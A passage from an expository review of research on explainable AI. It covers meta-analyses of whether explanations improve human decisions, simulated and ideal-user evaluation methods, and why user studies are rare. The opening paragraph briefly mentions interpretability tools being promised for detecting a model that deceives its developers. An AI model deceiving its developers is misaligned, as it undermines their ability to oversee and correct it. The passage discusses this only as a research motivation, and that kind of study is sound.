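Another reply to the negative results is that research on model internals has aims besides finding faults. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize explanation methods but exempt work whose main goal is to understand deep learning scientifically. This exemption may cover much of mechanistic interpretability research.

The exemption is reasonable for a paper that only describes how a network computes something, under Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evaluation should match the claim. But advocates of sparse autoencoders have often promised practical uses too, such as detecting a model that is deceiving its developers. Smith and colleagues argue that if the method will eventually be useful for such ambitious tasks, it should already make something new possible. Marks takes a similar view of interpretability in general, that even vague and approximate versions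 should already be useful.

This argument is not conclusive, because people can take a long time to find an application for a scientific tool. But some of the negative results matter even if the aim is scientific. If a sparse autoencoder recovers fewer than a tenth of the known features in artificial data, that counts against it both as a description of a network and as a tool for auditors.

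## What the pooled experiments show, and whether the type of explanation matters

Explanations did not detectably improve the fraud analysts' decisions, but they helped factory workers find more defects. A meta-analysis combines experiments like these to estimate the average effect and how much the effect varies. Haag's 2026 meta-analysis pools 33 studies from 27 articles.

### A large gain over no help and a small gain over the prediction

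Haag included only tasks in which each answer is right or wrong, and only studies that showed the explanation during the task. Experiments on forward simulation did not qualify. Haag excluded another 82 reports because they had no control group of people who worked either without help or with the prediction alone.

The studies used different tasks, so Haag converted each result into a standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

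SMD = (average with explanation − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

An SMD can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen person with an explanation does better than a randomly chosen person from the control group. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, this chance is Φ(SMD ÷ √2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An explanation that made no difference would give 50%.

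| Explanation and prediction compared with | Participants | SMD | 95% interval | Chance of beating a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 64% |
| Prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 52.5% |

If the standard deviation of individual accuracy were ten percentage points, people with a prediction and an explanation would get about five more answers right out of 100 than people without help, but only about one more than people with the prediction alone. Haag concludes that most of the gain comes from the prediction. The two rows draw on partly different studies, so subtracting one SMD from the other would not give the prediction's exact contribution.

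An SMD also depends on test length. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) notes that some experiments measure a person's accuracy on 15 images and others on 500. Shorter tests give noisier scores, which increases the spread and shrinks the SMD. For example, suppose people are right 75% of the time on average, their true skill has a standard deviation of five percentage points, and an explanation adds one percentage point. The SMD would be about 0.09 with 20 test cases and 0.17 with 200, although the explanation is equally useful in both tests.

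Haag attributes about half of the variation in the comparison with prediction alone to real differences between studies rather than chance. Most of these differences came from five of the 68 comparisons. Without those five, the average effect was 0.10 and the share of variation due to real differences fell to 15%. This could mean that explanations have a similar small benefit in most settings. But removing the most unusual results always makes the rest look more alike, and those five may come from the settings where explanations help or harm the most.

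### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials. The most common problem was that studies did not describe how people were assigned to groups or check that the groups were similar at the start. Other studies excluded many participants afterwards or gave no sign that the analysis had been planned in advance.

| Risk of bias | Studies | SMD against prediction alone | 95% interval |
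|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 4 | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The study counts cover the whole meta-analysis, including studies in which no group saw the prediction alone. The three levels differ significantly (p = 0.02). In the low-risk studies, the gain of 0.05 is not significant and corresponds to a 51.4% chance of beating a control. Excluding only the high-risk studies gives an average gain of 0.07, which is just short of significance (p = 0.06).

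Haag infers that the true benefit is probably smaller than 0.09. This is reasonable, but the low-risk studies do not show that the benefit is zero, because their interval also includes 0.09. The steady rise in the table is also less certain than the difference between the high-risk studies and the rest. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier version of the analysis, found an SMD of 0.07 at low risk, −0.02 with some concerns and 0.38 at high risk.

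In the comparison with no help, the gain was larger in studies at low risk of bias (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37), so bias did not inflate this result in the same way.

### How gains and losses cancel out

Explanations can change people's decisions even when they have little effect on average accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people classify reviews of beer and books and answer law-school questions. Some participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words. Those who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

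These two changes can cancel out. If the model is right 80% of the time, accepting right advice three percentage points more often adds 2.4 points to accuracy (0.8 × 3), and accepting wrong advice 12 points more often subtracts 2.4 (0.2 × 12). Such an imbalance is plausible when people already accept nearly all the right advice, because that rate can't rise much further. A meta-analysis of accuracy would record zero effect, just as it would if nobody had read the explanations.

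Explanations can also have opposing effects on the same people. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, with or without feature attributions. The researchers examined how often participants gave up a correct first judgment for a wrong recommendation. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer of these mistakes. But people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and gave it more responsibility for the decision, and both were associated with more of these mistakes.

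This is weaker evidence about causes than a comparison between the two groups, because Matschak and colleagues could randomly assign the explanations but could only measure trust and feelings of responsibility, not assign them. People who trust an AI more may also differ in other ways. Still, the evidence suggests one reason why making a model easier to follow may not improve decisions.

### Few professionals in the pool

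Haag's appendix lists only one of the 33 studies as having a medical sample. In that study (Gombolay and colleagues, 2024), people with medical backgrounds made neurological diagnoses, and explanations did not consistently improve their accuracy. The appendix contains little information about occupations, so other studies may also have included professionals. For example, its summary of a hate-speech experiment mentions moderators without specifying whether moderation was their job.

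Participants in the pooled experiments looked for rotten strawberries, guessed which city a street photograph showed, decided whether mushrooms were edible and predicted whether defendants would reoffend. These tasks suggest that the pooled figure of 0.09 comes mostly from people doing tasks set for the experiment.

One of Haag's rules makes this more likely. It excludes experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because what they learn in one condition can affect the next. This is a good statistical reason, as the order effects in the fraud experiments show. But professionals are scarce, so researchers often have each of them work under every condition. Both fraud experiments and both melanoma experiments did this, so none of them could qualify. The factory experiment used separate groups, but it is not among the 27 articles.

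The pooled results also measure only accuracy, so they would not show whether an explanation slowed people down or led them to miss serious mistakes rather than minor ones.

### Earlier and broader meta-analyses

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found almost the same averages in an earlier review with less evidence, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, which pooled nine articles. Across 999 observations, they compared giving people a prediction with an explanation to giving them the prediction alone, and found an SMD of 0.07, which is not statistically significant.

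Haag's 27 articles include eight of the nine that Schemmer and colleagues analyzed, so Haag's result does not independently confirm theirs. It mainly adds precision. Haag's interval for the average effect runs from 0.01 to 0.16, whereas Schemmer and colleagues could not rule out an average harm of 0.15 or an average benefit of 0.30.

The estimated range for the true effect in another study is −0.59 to 0.74. This range matters more than the average to a merchant considering explanations, because the merchant will use them in one particular setting. The range is wide partly because it comes from only 11 comparisons.

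The two meta-analyses also differ in what they count as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues include confidence scores, while Haag treats a prediction with a confidence score as prediction-only support. If confidence scores help people judge when the model is likely to be wrong, counting them as explanations would make explanations look more helpful, and putting them in the control group would make explanations look less helpful.

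Vaccaro and colleagues collected a broader set of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, whether or not the AI offered an explanation.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanation against people alone | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanation against AI-assisted people without one | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
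| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

The last row uses a harder test, comparing people using AI with whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone. On average, people using AI did worse than the better of the two, though they usually beat people without it. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

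Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. When judging whether hotel reviews were real or fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

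These results did not differ significantly by whether the AI gave an explanation or by type of participant. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because the analysis mostly compares different experiments. If researchers tend to add explanations when the task is hard, this comparison could hide a real benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few studies to detect whether explanations help only in combination with other factors.

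### Explanations with feedback

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) looked for one such combination. They went back to the 74 papers collected by Vaccaro and colleagues and recorded whether participants were told the right answer after making their decisions. Participants received this feedback in only ten of the papers, usually after every case. Feedback could make explanations more useful by showing people which of the model's reasons to trust, as it might for the fraud analysts in their daily work.

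The table shows how people with AI performed compared with people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. Positive numbers mean the combination did better than both.

| | No feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Studies without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94) in studies with explanations, but there was no evidence that it mattered in studies without them. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful for outperforming both people and AI only when people can learn from feedback.

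The pattern is interesting, but "only" is too strong. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways. Just five of the papers with feedback also gave explanations, and three of their seven tasks come from Bansal and colleagues. The numbers also don't measure what an explanation adds to a prediction. An explanation could help people do better than they would with the prediction alone, but the result would still count as negative here if they did worse than the AI.

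Some results do not fit the conclusion either. Alufaisan and colleagues (2021) gave participants both feedback and explanations, yet their result was the most negative in Schemmer and colleagues' comparison of explanations with predictions alone. In the experiment with neutral and persuasive explanations by GPT-4o, participants learned the right answer after every decision, but the explanations did not make them significantly more accurate.

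The idea is still worth testing directly, because the typical experiment gives people little chance to learn. Berger and colleagues found a median of 30 cases per participant, usually in a single session, and none of the 370 results came from routine work. Researchers could randomly assign participants to get explanations, feedback, both or neither. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should help more, beyond the prediction alone, when participants also get feedback.

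### Attributions, examples and counterfactuals

Explanation taxonomies would help people choose a method if some categories of explanation were more useful than others. Haag tested this for result-based taxonomies, which sort explanations by the form of their output and which Speith recommends for choosing a method. The estimates below compare each type of explanation with the prediction alone.

| Type of explanation | Haag's 2024 version | Haag's 2026 version |
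|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Example-based | 0.18 (−0.43 to 0.80) | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| Counterfactual | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.39) | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |

In the 2026 version, only feature attributions have a statistically significant benefit. But the differences between the three types are not significant (p = 0.49), so this doesn't show that attributions work and the others don't. Attributions have the narrowest interval, which makes it easier for a small benefit to reach significance. The ranking is also unstable, since attributions came last in the 2024 version, with 14 papers, and first in 2026, with 27.

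Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance. The data support only the weaker claim that nobody has yet shown a consistent difference. If the estimates for attributions and counterfactuals are treated as independent, attributions come out 0.13 higher, with a margin of error of about 0.25. Attributions could therefore be as much as 0.38 better, which is four times the average benefit of explanations, or slightly worse.

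The categories are also broad. Feature attributions include bar charts of SHAP values, highlighted words and heat maps, which may help people to different degrees. Haag groups counterfactuals with anchors, which are rules that describe when a prediction stays the same. For the headphones payment, an anchor might be "If the addresses differ and the card is new, the score will stay above 500 whatever else changes." This is nearly the opposite of a counterfactual. Alufaisan and colleagues used anchors, so their poor result counts against counterfactuals in Haag's analysis even though they tested none.

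Finally, the three averages come from different mixtures of tasks, people and models, so experiments that compare several types of explanation on the same task are more informative. Haag's appendix describes a few. Wang and Yin (2021) found that showing the importance of each feature worked best for predicting reoffending and forest cover. Humer and colleagues (2024) found that similar examples worked best for judging mushrooms. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) also found examples more effective than attributions for classifying images. Jakubik and colleagues (2022) found no significant difference between types in an experiment on loans.

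The best type of explanation may depend on the task, in which case averaging over many tasks would partly cancel out each type's advantages. But in small experiments with several groups, a different type can also come out best each time by chance.

Haag could not test the other usual distinctions in the taxonomies. For example, nearly all the studies used post-hoc explanations, so there were too few built-in ones for a comparison.

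### Whether the explanation fits the task

Haag explains the lack of a consistent winner with cognitive fit theory, which Vessey proposed in 1991 to make sense of conflicting experiments on graphs and tables. According to the theory, people perform better when the form of the information matches the task. A table suits someone who needs an exact figure, and a graph suits someone who needs to see a trend. When the match is poor, people have to convert the information in their heads, which takes effort and causes mistakes.

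The same could apply to explanations. Haag cites an experiment by Herm (2023) on classifying medical images, in which explanations of why the model gave its answer took less mental effort and led to better performance than explanations of what would change the answer. Thinking through hypothetical changes may distract someone who only has to name what is in the picture. Haag suggests that such thinking helps more when people are exploring how a system behaves. The factory result would also fit, because the workers' job is to find the fault and a heat map shows them where to look.

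But Haag did not measure fit in any of the 33 studies, and used the theory only afterwards to explain why type made no consistent difference. Almost any result can be explained this way, because whether an explanation fitted the task is inferred from whether it helped.

To test the theory, researchers would have to predict which explanation fits which task before collecting data. In the merchant's case, they could predict that similar past payments will help more in deciding whether the headphones payment is fraudulent, because they show how such cases turned out. A counterfactual should help more in telling a customer whose payment was blocked what to change, because it names the change. A separate group would then do each combination of task and explanation type. If fit matters, the more helpful type should differ between the two tasks.

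## Testing explanations with simulated and ideal users

An experiment that varies both the task and the type of explanation needs many groups of participants, and the merchant in the running example has only three analysts. Researchers have proposed two ways to narrow the choice of explanations before recruiting anyone. One is to train a program to do the user's task with each explanation and compare the resulting accuracies. The other is to calculate how much a perfectly rational user could gain from each one.

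### Training a program to do the user's task

The training approach comes from *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022). It has five steps:

1. Fix the use case, which must be a question with a known right answer. For example, users see a piece of furniture and the price a model predicts for it, and decide whether the model would predict a higher price if the item were longer.
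2. List everything the user would see, such as the item's height and length, the predicted price and a LIME explanation.
3. Generate many such cases and train a software agent to predict the right answer from what the user would see. Train a separate agent for each explanation, and one that sees no explanation.
4. Measure how often each agent is right on new cases. If the agent with LIME does clearly better than the one without an explanation, LIME provides usable information for this question.
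5. Test the most promising explanations on people.

The agent is a small neural network. The researchers don't specify how it should use the explanation, so it has to learn this from examples, as participants do in the training phase of a user study.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three use cases. For forward simulation, they compared the agents with the students in Hase and Bansal's experiment. For the other two, they recruited 20 people online for each explanation. One was the furniture question, and the other was to decide whether a model's training data had a particular error, in which the average age replaced the real ages of some high earners.

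Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested anchors and a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so it can serve as its own explanation.

| Task | Information shown | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| Say whether a longer item would cost more | Prediction only | 55.6% | 48.6% |
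| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| Say whether the ages are wrong | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

In the first two tasks, the agents in the table learned from 16 examples, about as many as the people did. In all three tasks, the explanations that helped the agents most also helped people most.

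Only LIME explanations helped with the furniture question, while SHAP and GAM were better for finding the wrong ages. LIME and SHAP were useful for different tasks, even though they are in the same class in a result-based taxonomy.

LIME suits the furniture question because its weights describe the model's behaviour near the item, so a positive weight for length suggests that a slightly longer item would cost more. SHAP instead compares the item with the average. If the price peaks at a certain length, an item just past the peak can have a positive SHAP contribution for length, even though making it longer would lower the price.

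The simulation also helped design the experiment on people. With only one case and its SHAP explanation per question, the agent correctly identified the wrong ages 63% of the time. With ten cases it was right 84% of the time, and with 1,000 it was always right. Chen and colleagues therefore showed people scatter plots of 1,000 explanations. If they had shown one explanation at a time, they might have wrongly concluded that SHAP was no use for this task.

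### How good the match with people is

The match is weakest for forward simulation, because the agents and the students did different tasks. Only the agents had explanations for the test cases. Their LIME explanations also included LIME's estimate of the model's output. When the agent received only LIME's weights, its accuracy after 16 examples fell from 94% to 86%, which is not clearly better than the 82% without an explanation. The student figures also combine forward simulation with Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test.

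The other two comparisons are fairer because Chen and colleagues gave people and agents the same information and showed every group the model's prediction. They therefore measured the effect of adding each explanation. LIME added 21 percentage points on the furniture question, and SHAP added 27 on the wrong ages.

But people who saw only the predictions found the wrong ages less often than they would have by guessing, which would be right about half the time. People who saw SHAP explanations did only 17 points better than guessing.

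The result can also depend on the type of agent. Chen and colleagues found that LightGBM, a model made of decision trees, needed more examples than the neural network to learn the furniture task. After 16 examples, its accuracy was 48% with every explanation and without one. After 64, it was 99.6% with LIME and still 48% with the others. They count this as the same ranking. But a researcher who used LightGBM and gave it as many examples as the participants had would have seen no reason to test LIME.

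### What an agent's accuracy leaves out

A successful agent shows that the answer can be worked out from the explanation, but not that people will manage it. On the furniture question, the agent with LIME was nearly perfect, while people with LIME averaged 69%. Their scores also varied much more than those of the other groups. Chen and colleagues think many participants learned to use LIME and others never did.

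People also bring expectations that an agent lacks. In a pilot study, many participants took a positive importance score for length to mean that a longer item would cost more. This is wrong for SHAP, and the researchers shortened the instructions to avoid encouraging it. In the final experiment, people with SHAP were right only 41% of the time, clearly worse than guessing, perhaps because some still read the scores this way. The agent did not have this expectation, so its result did not show that SHAP might mislead people.

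An agent can succeed even when the explanation explains nothing. For example, if a faulty method put a red dot beside every item whose price would rise, the agent would soon predict correctly every time. Chen and colleagues therefore advise checking first that explanations are faithful and stable.

All three use cases involve questions about the model, so none resembles fraud review. To apply the method to the merchant, researchers would train an agent to predict whether a payment is fraudulent from the payment details and the score, with or without SHAP. The agent can read every field at once, so it might gain nothing from having the important ones pointed out, even if a busy analyst might benefit. The agent also learns from the right answers how far to rely on the score, so it may not share people's tendency to accept a model's mistakes.

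### Which properties a task needs

LIME's success with furniture prices doesn't tell a researcher which explanation to try on the next task. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore compare properties of explanations instead of methods. Besides faithfulness, they consider two properties of feature attributions:

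- A sparse explanation gives most features a weight of zero.
- A robust explanation changes little when the input changes slightly.

These properties can conflict. Suppose a model's output generally rises with credit score but has many small ups and downs. A faithful explanation describes the small rise or fall near a given score, while a robust one describes the general rise.

Their simulated user is a decision tree that can apply at most two tests in a row, receives numbers rounded to one significant figure, and learns from ten examples. Another version represents people in a hurry by adding up only the two largest contributions in the explanation. These limits are crude, but researchers can change them and see whether a different explanation performs best. It is harder to tell what the simulation assumes about people when the simulated user is a neural network.

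The researchers then gave people the same tasks, disguised as medical decisions about aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed a comprehension check. This left about ten people for each combination of task and explanation.

| Task | Best explanation for simulated users | Result with all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the model used a forbidden feature | Faithful | Same |
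| Say how the output changes if one input changes | Robust | Only partly confirmed |
| Predict the model's output | Faithful or sparse | Only partly confirmed |
| Predict the model's output under time pressure | Sparse | No clear differences |

The result for forbidden features is useful to someone who has to check whether a loan model relies on gender. They need an explanation that doesn't leave out a small influence for the sake of simplicity.

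The simulation predicted 17 differences between explanations. Seven of them appeared among all participants, and none of the 17 was reversed. The groups were small, so the experiment may have missed some real differences among the other ten.

Nofshin and colleagues emphasise that 13 of the 17 differences appeared among the better-performing half of each group. This suggests that the simulation is a reasonable guide to what people can do once they have worked out how to use an explanation. But an employer can't assume that all its staff will perform as well as the better half, and an explanation is less useful if most people can't work out how to use it.

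The test conditions also favoured agreement. The researchers invented models in which the properties conflict. They chose many of the test questions because simulated users had answered them correctly only when given the explanation expected to be best. Agreement would probably be weaker on ordinary models and cases.

People may predict correctly without using the explanation. In the task about changing one input, many people with robust explanations did well by ignoring them and working out from the examples how each measurement affected the alien's risk. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that explanations that never changed were easier to ignore. Every participant had some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done just as well without one.

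### What an ideal user would gain

Guo and colleagues take the other approach and calculate the most that any user could gain. Their ideal user knows how often each possible combination of information goes with each outcome, updates beliefs correctly and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. If V is the information the user sees, the expected payoff is

R(V) = average over v of [ maxₐ E(u(a, s) | V = v) ]

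Here v is what the user sees in a particular case, a is the action, s is the true state (such as fraud or no fraud) and u is the payoff. The value of the information is R(V) − R(∅), where R(∅) is the payoff from the best single decision without the information.

In the merchant's 2022 experiment, for example, approving a fraud costs 3 times the value of the payment, and blocking a legitimate payment costs 0.8 times its value. If the risk of fraud is p, the expected cost is 3p for approving and 0.8 × (1 − p) for blocking. The ideal user picks the cheaper option, so they block the payment when the risk is above about 21%.

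Suppose the user knows only that a payment has a 60% risk of fraud. If blocking a legitimate payment costs 0.8, blocking this one has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. An explanation then shows whether the risk is 90% or 30%, which are equally likely. The user blocks the payment either way, at an expected cost of 0.08 if the risk is 90% and 0.56 if it is 30%. The average is still 0.32, so the explanation is worth nothing, even though the user learns a lot about the risk from it.

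Now suppose the payment has a 30% risk and the explanation shows that the risk is either 55% or 5%, with equal probability. Without the explanation, the user blocks the payment at an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. With it, the user still blocks at 55%, for an expected cost of 0.36, but approves at 5%, for an expected cost of 0.15. The average is 0.255, so the explanation is worth 0.305 times the value of the payment, or $128 for the $420 headphones.

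| Risk without the explanation | Risk with the explanation | Expected cost without | Expected cost with | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% or 30% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 30% | 55% or 5% | 0.56 | 0.255 | 0.305 |

An explanation's value depends on what each mistake costs as well as on the information it gives. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, and a user who did the same would block a payment only when the risk was above 50%. The first explanation would then raise accuracy from 60% to 80%, and the second from 70% to 75%. A researcher who measured accuracy would therefore prefer the first explanation, even though it is worth nothing to the merchant.

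When the costs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues propose repeating the calculation for a range of payoffs and reporting the worst case.

### Why SHAP is worth nothing to an ideal user

The user in these examples knew only one number about the payment. A fraud analyst also sees the payment details and the model's score, and this changes the calculation. SHAP computes its explanation from the payment and the model, so someone who fully knew both could work out the explanation without being shown it. In symbols, if x is the payment, ŷ the score and z the explanation,

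P(fraud | x, ŷ, z) = P(fraud | x, ŷ)

The ideal user estimates the same risk with or without the explanation, so they make the same decision and get the same payoff. Guo and colleagues prove this for any explanation computed from the input and the prediction. LIME's random sampling adds no information about fraud, because the randomness is unrelated to it.

By the same argument, a user who has all the model's inputs and knows how often each kind of payment is fraudulent gains nothing from the model's score. Real analysts don't have this knowledge, so the merchant uses a model.

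Explanations can therefore help only because people's knowledge, attention or reasoning is limited. Guo and colleagues describe three kinds of imperfect user:

- A misinformed user takes in only a blurred version of the case. An analyst may overlook that the card is new to the shop because the screen is full of other details. An explanation helps if it is easier to use than the details themselves.
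- A misoptimising user has accurate beliefs but doesn't always choose the best action, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation can help this user judge when to accept the model's recommendation, if the reasons it gives can be compared with what the user already knows.
- An uninformed user knows nothing about how the details or the predictions relate to fraud, and so has no basis for judging a list of reasons. This user needs an explanation that says something about the outcome directly, such as the chance that the prediction is correct.

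In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about her paper with Guo and Ustun, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such statements of uncertainty as explainable AI.

Explanations could still be useful despite the proof, but anyone who claims that SHAP helps fraud analysts should say which of the analysts' limitations it is supposed to overcome. If analysts overlook important details, highlighting those details on the screen might work as well as SHAP.

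### Checks before recruiting anyone

The ideal user gains nothing from SHAP, but the calculation can show whether an explanation could help with a task. Guo and colleagues recommend two checks before an experiment.

The first is to compare the payoff of an ideal user who knows the details of each case with the payoff from the best fixed decision. At the merchant, about 15% of the reviewed payments are fraudulent, so the best fixed decision is to approve everything. If the details could only separate payments with a 10% risk from those with a 20% risk, the ideal user would still approve them all. No explanation could improve on this by helping analysts use the details better, so an experiment would waste their time.

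The second check uses decisions that people made without explanations. The researchers calculate how well an ideal user could do by seeing only those decisions, then how much better that user could do by seeing the case details. A small difference means people already use most of the available information.

Neither check depends on the explanation, so they can be used to screen tasks but not to choose between LIME and SHAP. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues calculate how much each would help an ideal user who saw nothing else, as in the fraud example. They warn that this ranking may not match how well the explanations work in practice. They also criticise Chen and colleagues for relying on the information in an explanation. A plain statement that the model is often wrong gives little information about any one case, but it could help more than a detailed explanation if it leads people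 to use their own knowledge.

Guo and colleagues applied the checks to two earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value available in the text, which left plenty of room for improvement. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer and book reviews, the explanations added almost nothing useful to what people's own decisions already captured.

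| Experiment | Explanation | Gain in accuracy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine or fake hotel reviews | Highlighted words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| | Randomly highlighted words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Positive or negative beer and book reviews | Four types | −2 to +1 | Close to zero |

The checks would have identified the experiment in which explanations helped. But Guo and colleagues already knew the results, and two experiments are too few to show that the checks are reliable.

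Guo and colleagues also give too little attention to the random highlights, which served as a placebo. People who saw them gained seven points, while people who saw the real highlights gained ten. Only three points can therefore be credited to the choice of words, and even that difference may be due to chance. The calculation shows that people had room to improve, but it doesn't explain why random highlights helped them.

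### Where the ideal user is a poor guide

The ideal user's payoff is hard to estimate when the cases are images or text. Every hotel review is different, so a program that memorized them all would seem to get every answer right. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and treating each group as a single case. But people who read the full reviews can notice differences within a group, so they could do better than the supposed maximum. Guo and colleagues therefore say that participants should see the simplified cases too, but this makes the experiment less like real work.

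The calculation also assumes that the researchers have listed everything that matters to the user. A reader of Hullman's blog post imagined an AI adviser that tells a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, she might enrol anyway out of indignation. The explanation would then lower her score on the measure the researchers chose, although she might be glad she received it. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers specify the wrong decision problem.

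### Language models in place of people

Guo and colleagues also simulated a user. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another without them. A third language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for a human auditor and judged whether samples of text came from the model trained on toxic comments. It made these judgments both with and without descriptions of the sparse autoencoder latents that were most important for the text.

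An ideal user would gain almost as much from three latents as from five. Qwen's accuracy rose by two percentage points with three latents and four points with five, but remained well below the ideal user's. Guo and colleagues conclude that Qwen failed to use all the available information and suggest that training might help. Their result applies to Qwen, and they did not check whether people would gain as much or miss the same clues.

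Nofshin and colleagues warn that simulating a user with a language model brings in hidden assumptions about memory and learning. The model may remember and apply a complicated explanation that a person would give up on. It can also miss clues that a person might notice, as the agent in AuditBench may have done.

Whether this matters depends on who will do the job. If a company plans to have an AI agent audit its models, the agent is the intended user, and testing the tools with it on real audits would be an application-grounded evaluation. If the company employs human auditors, the same test is only a proxy task, and the company still needs to find out whether the tools help its auditors.

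## Why usefulness is so seldom tested

Researchers use simulated users partly because experiments with real ones are slow and expensive. Critics of the field also attribute the scarcity of such experiments to conferences' preference for new methods, to the design of methods without a particular user or task in mind, and to taxonomies organised around how methods work. The evidence is much stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

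### Experts' time and realistic conditions

Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe from experience what testing usefulness requires. Both worked on the 2022 fraud experiment, which repeatedly took the analysts away from their normal work. It also depended on a partner company, Feedzai, that had past transactions with known outcomes. Most researchers who invent an explanation method have neither the analysts nor the transactions.

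In another project, Chen and Talwalkar's group used stand-in users and a proxy for the real task, which is choosing a reviewer for a conference submission with the help of a model that scores the candidates. Most participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods believed the highlights were helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions. Participants did better than with the scores alone when the researchers highlighted similar passages in the two documents they had to match, although those highlights don't explain the model at all. This fairly cheap experiment revealed a harmful explanation and a promising alternative, which the group still has to test in more realistic conditions.

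Even with money and access, user studies are hard to design. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, point out that a good one requires knowledge of the mathematics, of research on how people use computers, and of daily engineering practice. It also has to be realistic without taking participants more than about an hour. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, add that these demands conflict. Machine-learning practitioners all have their own ways of working, so giving everyone the same set-up makes the task less realistic, but the experimenter can't compare the results if the set-ups differ.

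These costs are a good explanation for the shortage of application-grounded evaluations, but a weaker one for papers with no human test at all, since people recruited online will do a short task for a few dollars. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, on anecdotal evidence, that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because of the time and expense. But they note that such studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers have to pay participants too, so training and the expectations of a field must also matter.

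The problem may not be limited to explanations. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Suh and colleagues did their count, researchers in medicine, privacy and security told the team that missing validation is common in those fields too. A researcher in disability studies described developers who test tools for blind people on sighted people wearing blindfolds. This evidence comes from conversations at a conference, not a count, but it suggests that different fields share some of the causes.

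### What conferences publish

If reviewers reward new methods, a researcher has more to gain from inventing a second method than from testing the first. The counts given earlier fit this account, since new methods far outnumbered user studies at the main machine-learning conferences. But the counts cover only accepted papers, so they can't show that reviewers prefer new methods. Showing that would require comparing acceptance rates for submissions with and without user studies.

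*Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) describes a 2023 workshop that Srinivas helped organise specifically for practical applications of explanations. Few of the submissions were about applications, though one used explanations to improve the manufacture of solar cells. Rejections by reviewers can't explain this shortage, because it was already present in the submissions.

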